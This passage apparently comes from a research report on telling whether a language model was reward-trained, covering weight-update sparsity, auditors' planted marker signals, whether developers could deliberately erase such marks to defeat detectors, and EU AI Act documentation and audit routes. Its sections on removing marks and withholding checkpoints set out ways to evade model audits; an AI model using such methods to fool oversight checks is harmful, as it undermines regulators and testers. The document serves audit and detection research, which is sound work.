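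With the relative threshold, Zhu and colleagues report 36% to 92% unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning, so the two ranges don't overlap. With the fixed threshold, Wu and colleagues found 60% unchanged in one supervised model and 47% in one reward-trained model.

A more basic problem is that a sparse update doesn't show that the developer used a reward. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a model to imitate its own correct answers, 91% of its weights stayed the same, whereas DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. They conclude that sparsity comes mainly from training on text that the model was already likely to write, which happens both in reinforcement learning and when a model imitates its own filtered answers. A very dense update is therefore reasonable evidence that training included text from elsewhere.

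Zhu and colleagues think the direction of the changes is more distinctive than their number. A weight matrix amplifies some directions in its input more than others. They report that reinforcement learning mostly preserves the most amplified directions, while supervised fine-tuning rotates them. Jin and colleagues, however, found nearly identical rotation curves for the two methods. Zhu and colleagues' evidence is stronger because it covers more models, but a tester would still need to know how often relying on this pattern would misidentify models with unfamiliar training histories.

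Separate reinforcement learning runs from one starting model also tend to change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared two runs in one layer and found that, of the weights changed in either run, about 58% were changed in both, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. Wu and colleagues found that the updates were almost orthogonal, so the runs are more alike in which weights they change than in how they change them. A tester could train a comparison model and look for this overlap, but would first have to check that imitation doesn't produce it too.

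Some methods that preserve diversity leave the sparsity in place. Mukherjee and colleagues found 69.8% of weights unchanged with a KL penalty and 68.8% without one. In Zhu and colleagues' table, training Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO left 79.9% of weights unchanged, and training it with DAPO left 79.7%. The much longer ProRL run left only 38% unchanged, so extended training can make the sparsity less pronounced. Pass@k objectives and diversity rewards also train on the model's own samples, so we expect similarly sparse updates from them, but neither group's table includes such a model.

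A tester can also ask what training taught the model, without trying to identify the training method. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes several tools for this, including one that lists the tokens whose probability fine-tuning most often raises in ordinary text. For Zhang and colleagues' model, the list might well include "Alright" and "Wait". Researchers have mostly tried these tools on hidden triggers and narrow changes such as implanted false facts, so their usefulness for reward-trained reasoning models is uncertain.

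### Planted signals

An auditor who can influence the training data can plant a mark instead of relying on those that training happens to leave. Chen and colleagues consider a provider that promises not to train on documents its users upload. The auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker and asks questions that elicit an unusual pattern near the start of the answer, such as a sequence of emojis. The auditor then gives feedback that favours the pattern only when the marker is present. If the provider uses these documents in reinforcement learning, the model should become slightly more likely to produce the pattern when the marker is present.

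To test for this, the auditor compares the log-probability of the pattern with and without the marker in new documents. If the marker raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.002, the difference in log-probability is 0.69. The score is the average difference over many documents. Calculating it requires the probability of a pattern that the model may never write, so an interface that lists only the most likely tokens may not be enough. The auditor could instead estimate the probabilities by repeated sampling, but that would take many more queries.

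Chen and colleagues trained 100 models for each of two tasks, half of them with the documents. When planted examples made up 1% of the training data, the AUC was 0.76 on both tasks. On question answering, the test caught 67% of the violating models (uncertainty range 33% to 77%) and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. In reinforcement learning datasets of 31,000 to 144,000 examples, 1% is about 300 to 1,400 planted interactions, all of which must pass the provider's filtering.

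A single positive result doesn't prove that a provider broke its promise. When half the models are violators, 87% of the flagged models are violators. If only one in twenty were, the figure would be about 26%.

Chen and colleagues also set their threshold using 50 models that they knew had not been trained on the data. A real auditor wouldn't have such models, but could prepare twenty markers, plant one chosen at random and check whether it scores highest. If the provider never used the data, this would happen only one time in twenty.

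The test also addresses a narrower question than whether a model had reward training, because all the models in the experiment had reinforcement learning and differed only in whether it used the documents. A provider that simply imitated the logged answers would probably reproduce the pattern too, because the answers contain it.

We expect planted signals to survive methods that only rebalance equally rewarded answers, because the auditor's feedback makes the rewards unequal. A strong KL penalty should weaken the signals, because it limits the effect of small differences in reward. Chen and colleagues tested PPO and GRPO, so these predictions still need testing.

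## Whether a developer could remove the marks on purpose

Developers who reduce the marks of reward training usually want a model that solves more problems. A developer could also remove the marks to defeat a test, although no case seems to be publicly documented. Experiments on diversity suggest that a developer could remove some marks individually, but removing several together while keeping the gain in accuracy would be much harder. Withholding the earlier checkpoints that testers need would be easier than removing any marks.

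### Removal as a side effect and as an aim

The same change to training can both improve a model and remove marks of reward optimisation. DIVER's textual bonus was meant to improve exploration, but it would probably also weaken a detector based on edit distance. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language made R1 easier to read and also removed one mark, the mixing of languages.

A developer who adds variety to improve performance has no reason to add more once it stops helping the model solve problems, while one trying to defeat a detector would keep going until the detector failed, and might accept lower accuracy. A tester who sees only the finished model can't reliably tell which aim the developer had, so evidence of intent would have to come from the developer's records or staff.

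### Who might want to hide reward training

Leaderboards give developers a reason to train on benchmark questions and hide it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* and found that further ordinary training could weaken the signals existing detectors use while preserving most of the inflated score. The ten detectors they tested did not include Min-kNN Distance, which came later.

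The same experiments suggest that contaminating reward training with benchmark questions may not help much, at least in short runs. A Qwen model averaged 39.7% with the questions and 40.5% without them, and a Llama model averaged 37.6% with them and 35.4% without. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference overall, so a developer who briefly contaminated reward training might have little advantage to conceal.

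A company that trained on a competitor's outputs might want to hide where its model came from, especially if the competitor's terms of use forbid such training. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* found that model-specific traces can survive distillation, so the company would have some reason to worry.

A developer might also want to hide what it rewarded. It might have rewarded answers that keep users talking, or trained on customers' documents after promising not to. More innocently, it might want to protect a commercially valuable reward function. Reward-proportional sampling could undermine this secrecy by making the reward easier to infer from the trained and reference models' probabilities.

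The absence of documented cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because successful concealment would be hard to document. But no major leaderboard or regulator is known to test routinely for reward training, so developers have had little reason to defeat such tests.

### Why removal might be feasible

A developer can compute every published measure and train on it. Training with Darling raised the number of semantically different answers above the starting model's level, and pass@k training removed the crossover on several benchmarks. Dymetman's filtered model also shows that accuracy does not conflict in principle with variety among correct answers.

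A developer might also try to remove the marks by training one model with rewards, keeping its correct answers and training a second model to imitate them. The second model never receives a reward, so the developer could truthfully say that it was not trained with reinforcement learning. Its weights may also have changed in ways more typical of imitation.

Filtering the answers a model is trained to imitate has much the same effect as a reward, because keeping correct answers and discarding wrong ones is equivalent to scoring them 1 and 0. Min-kNN Distance still identified training prompts after distillation. Imitation therefore makes it harder to say which method a developer used, but it doesn't make the model look like one that had no post-training.

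### Why joint removal is harder

A tester can apply several measures, and a method that restores one may push another further away. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports three measures for correct answers from an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, with eight attempts per problem. These are the results on MATH-500 for the starting model, GRPO and two methods that the paper uses for comparison:

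| Model | Variety of equations | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.049 |
| GRPO | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.033 |
| Unlikely | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.106 |
| R1-Zero-Div | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.089 |

GRPO lowered the variety of equations, meaning and wording. R1-Zero-Div raised the variety of equations to more than twice the starting level and nearly doubled the variety of meaning, but its wording was less varied than GRPO's. The method labelled Unlikely showed a similar split between meaning and wording. A tester who looked only at embeddings would find no narrowing in R1-Zero-Div or Unlikely, but one who looked at wording would find more narrowing in both than after GRPO.

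The increases are also marks, because an equation score of 0.99 would be easy to notice when the starting model scored 0.42. On the other five benchmarks, R1-Zero-Div also scored well above the starting model for equations, but its wording was less varied than GRPO's on only three of them. The measures therefore conflict often but not inevitably. These methods weren't designed to return all three scores to their starting values, so their failure to do so doesn't prove that no method could.

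Restoring whole strategies seems harder than restoring surface variety. *DyJR* (2026) introduces a method that replays earlier responses during training. On 50 mathematics problems with 16 solutions each, a model trained this way used more strategies than a GRPO model but fewer than the base model. The sample is small. The count also includes coherent strategies that led to wrong answers, so it isn't clear how much of the recovery was in correct solutions.

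Removing the marks is harder if the developer wants to keep the accuracy gain. Applying DPH-RL's loss to every prompt removed a crossover but somewhat reduced single-answer accuracy, and mixing in an earlier checkpoint's weights recovered only some of the lost Countdown solutions. If a model has become much more accurate than its reference, the gain is itself evidence of training that the developer can't remove without losing the benefit, though it doesn't reveal which method improved the model.

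### What diversity experiments can tell us about concealment

Both sides of this argument rely on experiments designed to increase variety or accuracy. The researchers usually optimised one measure of variety at a time, and none of them tried to match a reference model on a full set of tests.

A determined developer might remove more of the marks than these results suggest. It could optimise several measures together, and would only need to bring each one close enough to the reference level to avoid suspicion, which is easier than restoring every lost strategy. It could also spend much more on training than the academic groups that ran most of these experiments.

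The failures in diversity research occurred even though the researchers were motivated to succeed. Lee and colleagues directly rewarded variety of approaches, yet a held-out judge counted fewer approaches than after GRPO. A better reward might succeed, but a developer trying to fool a judge of strategies would face the same problem and also wouldn't know which judge the tester would use.

We therefore think a developer could quite plausibly defeat one published detector, especially one that relies on wording. With the methods published so far, a developer is less likely to defeat a varied set of tests without losing much accuracy. In a direct experiment, one team would train models and another would try to identify them, with imitation-trained models included as controls. No such experiment seems to exist for reward training.

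### Keeping some measures private

If a developer doesn't know what a tester measures, it can't train on that measure directly. But changing a public measure may also change a private one. Suppose reward training lowers both by two standard deviations, where the standard deviation is the normal spread between models. The developer then restores the public measure completely. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the private measure would perform as follows:

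| Effect on the private measure | Remaining gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of its fall is reversed | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 50% of its fall is reversed | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| No change | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| It falls by half as much again | 3.0 | 0.98 |

In the first row, the two measures are so closely related that secrecy adds almost nothing. For example, counting distinct three-word sequences would probably not help much after a developer had trained on the number of distinct four-word sequences. In the last row, the developer's effort makes the model easier to detect, as with wording after R1-Zero-Div.

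The correlation that matters is the one during the developer's optimisation. Two measures can move together across ordinary models and separate once training targets one of them, as the two judges did in the approach-reward experiment. But measures of surface variety and counts of approaches agree fairly well when a model has collapsed onto a single approach, so repairing a severe collapse might improve both. We therefore expect a private measure to be most useful after a developer has fixed the obvious narrowing.

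Using many private measures also raises the risk of false accusations. If five independent tests each wrongly flag 5% of models that were not reward-trained, about 23% of those models will fail at least one test. To bring that back to 5%, each test must wrongly flag only about 1%. With a gap of two standard deviations between reward-trained models and other models, a single test would then detect 37% of reward-trained models instead of 64%.

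Keeping a measure secret also becomes less effective over time, because developers can learn something about it from each published verdict. A company accused on the basis of a secret test also can't easily challenge the result. A tester could reduce both problems by having an independent body validate the measure on models with known training histories, then retiring it after a limited number of uses.

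### Documentation owed to regulators

A provider's records can settle questions that a model's behaviour leaves open. *Article 53* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation that includes the training and testing process, and to give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models. This duty has applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had enforcement powers that allow it to request documentation, run evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

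The *Model Documentation Form* gives a good idea of what these records would contain. It belongs to a voluntary Code of Practice that providers can use to demonstrate compliance. It includes fields for:

- the main stages and methods of training, and what the provider designed the model to optimise for, in about 400 words;
- the reasons for key design choices, in about 200 words;
- how the provider obtained its data, including the models and methods that generated any synthetic data;
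- the name of any earlier model on the market that the provider modified.

A candid answer to the first item would show whether a provider used reinforcement learning, which is hard to establish with behavioural tests. The synthetic-data field should also show whether a model learned from the outputs of a reward-trained teacher. A tester could use the name of an earlier model to choose a reference model.

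The answers might still be too general to identify a diversity-preserving method. The form's example describes post-training in one sentence, as ten passes over a dataset of human preferences. An equally brief answer about RLVR could leave out the reward function, the entropy bonus and how the training handled diversity.

Outside researchers wouldn't normally see these answers. The fields on training methods are for the AI Office and national authorities, which must request them, explain why they need them and keep them confidential. Companies that build on the model receive a different set of information without these fields.

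Coverage is also uneven. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the Code's signatories. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Providers outside the Code still have legal duties but can meet them in another way. Article 53, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also contains an exception for openly licensed models with public weights, unless they pose systemic risk. Many small research models could therefore lack this documentation, although a tester would have their weights.

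Other disclosures reveal less about rewards. The Commission's *EU explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* calls for a broad summary without much technical detail, mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. The summary might name some data sources, but we wouldn't expect it to describe a reward. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to provide one, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Mandatory Template for Disclosing AI Training Data* (2025). GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that signatories of the Code's safety chapter must also describe how they intend a model to behave, but its training may have rewarded different behaviour.

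The AI Office has begun to use its powers, though apparently not to investigate reward training. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq reports that some requests concerned safety, security and external evaluations, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

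### Checkpoints, auditors and insiders

Outsiders can use released checkpoints to measure the effect of each training stage, as they did with Olmo 3. Zhang and colleagues note that many recent releases include only the reward-trained model, without its base checkpoint or reinforcement learning data. A developer that wanted to hide the effects of reward training could withhold these too, without changing the model. Nobody could infer from this that the developer meant to conceal anything, because the practice is already common.

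A tester who has the checkpoints from before and after a reinforcement learning stage can see what changed, but would still have to infer the reward and trust that the developer labelled the checkpoints correctly. The EU form has a field for evidence of authenticity, such as a secure hash (a short code that changes if the file changes). The tester could use a hash of the released model to confirm which file the documentation describes, but not how the provider trained it.

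An outside auditor with access to the training code, logs and intermediate checkpoints could inspect the reward function directly. To check that the records are genuine, the auditor could rerun a short part of training and see whether it approximately reproduces the next checkpoint. The AI Act may provide a legal route to this access. If a provider's information is insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, and allows the Commission to appoint independent experts and request access to source code. It is less certain whether such an evaluation would extend to training logs and old checkpoints.

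Insiders may be the best source of evidence about intent. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel that engineers, contractors and compliance staff can use to report suspected violations to the AI Office. An engineer might know that a team added a diversity reward to defeat a detector, even if the technical documentation described it only as a way to improve exploration. Using such a reward wouldn't in itself break the documentation rules, but giving the AI Office misleading information about it could lead to a fine.

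Behavioural tests could still help regulators decide where to look. If a provider reported only supervised fine-tuning on human-written text, but its model had very sparse weight changes and a clear crossover against its reference, the AI Office would have grounds to ask for more detail. The marks wouldn't have to prove that the provider used reinforcement learning, because the training records could show whether it did.
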